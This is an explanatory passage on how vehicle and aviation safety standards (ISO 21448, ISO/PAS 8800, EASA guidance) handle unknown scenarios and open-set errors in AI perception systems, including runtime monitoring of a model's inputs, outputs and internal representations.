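ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without any part breaking, such as when a detector can't handle a scene. It sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know of them. Developers must reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and look for unknown ones through analysis and testing. They must also keep watching for new hazards after the vehicles are in use.

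"Unknown" means something different here than in open-set detection. A sheep on the road is a known scenario if the engineers have listed animals as a hazard, even if the detector has no class for sheep. The engineers could address it with lidar or a lower speed, without using a rejection score.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It covers hazards caused by insufficient outputs from an AI component, which would include open-set errors and ignored objects. Neither document sets a maximum open-set error rate, so a developer has to justify a threshold by its effect on the whole vehicle's safety.

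According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), machine learning guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes three things to monitor during operation: the model's input, its output and its internal representation of the situation. Input monitoring checks whether the system is operating in the conditions its developers designed it for, such as daylight or a certain range of weather. Output monitoring includes uncertainty estimates and ensembles, and GMM-Det would fit here because it scores logits.

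The same paper argues that there is still no method for monitoring a model's internal representation. It proposes discarding a prediction if the features the model normally relies on are absent, even when the image looks ordinary and the model's confidence is high. This could reveal that a landing system has estimated its position without seeing the runway. It would help less with a sheep labelled "cow", because a sheep can activate the features the detector uses to recognise cows.
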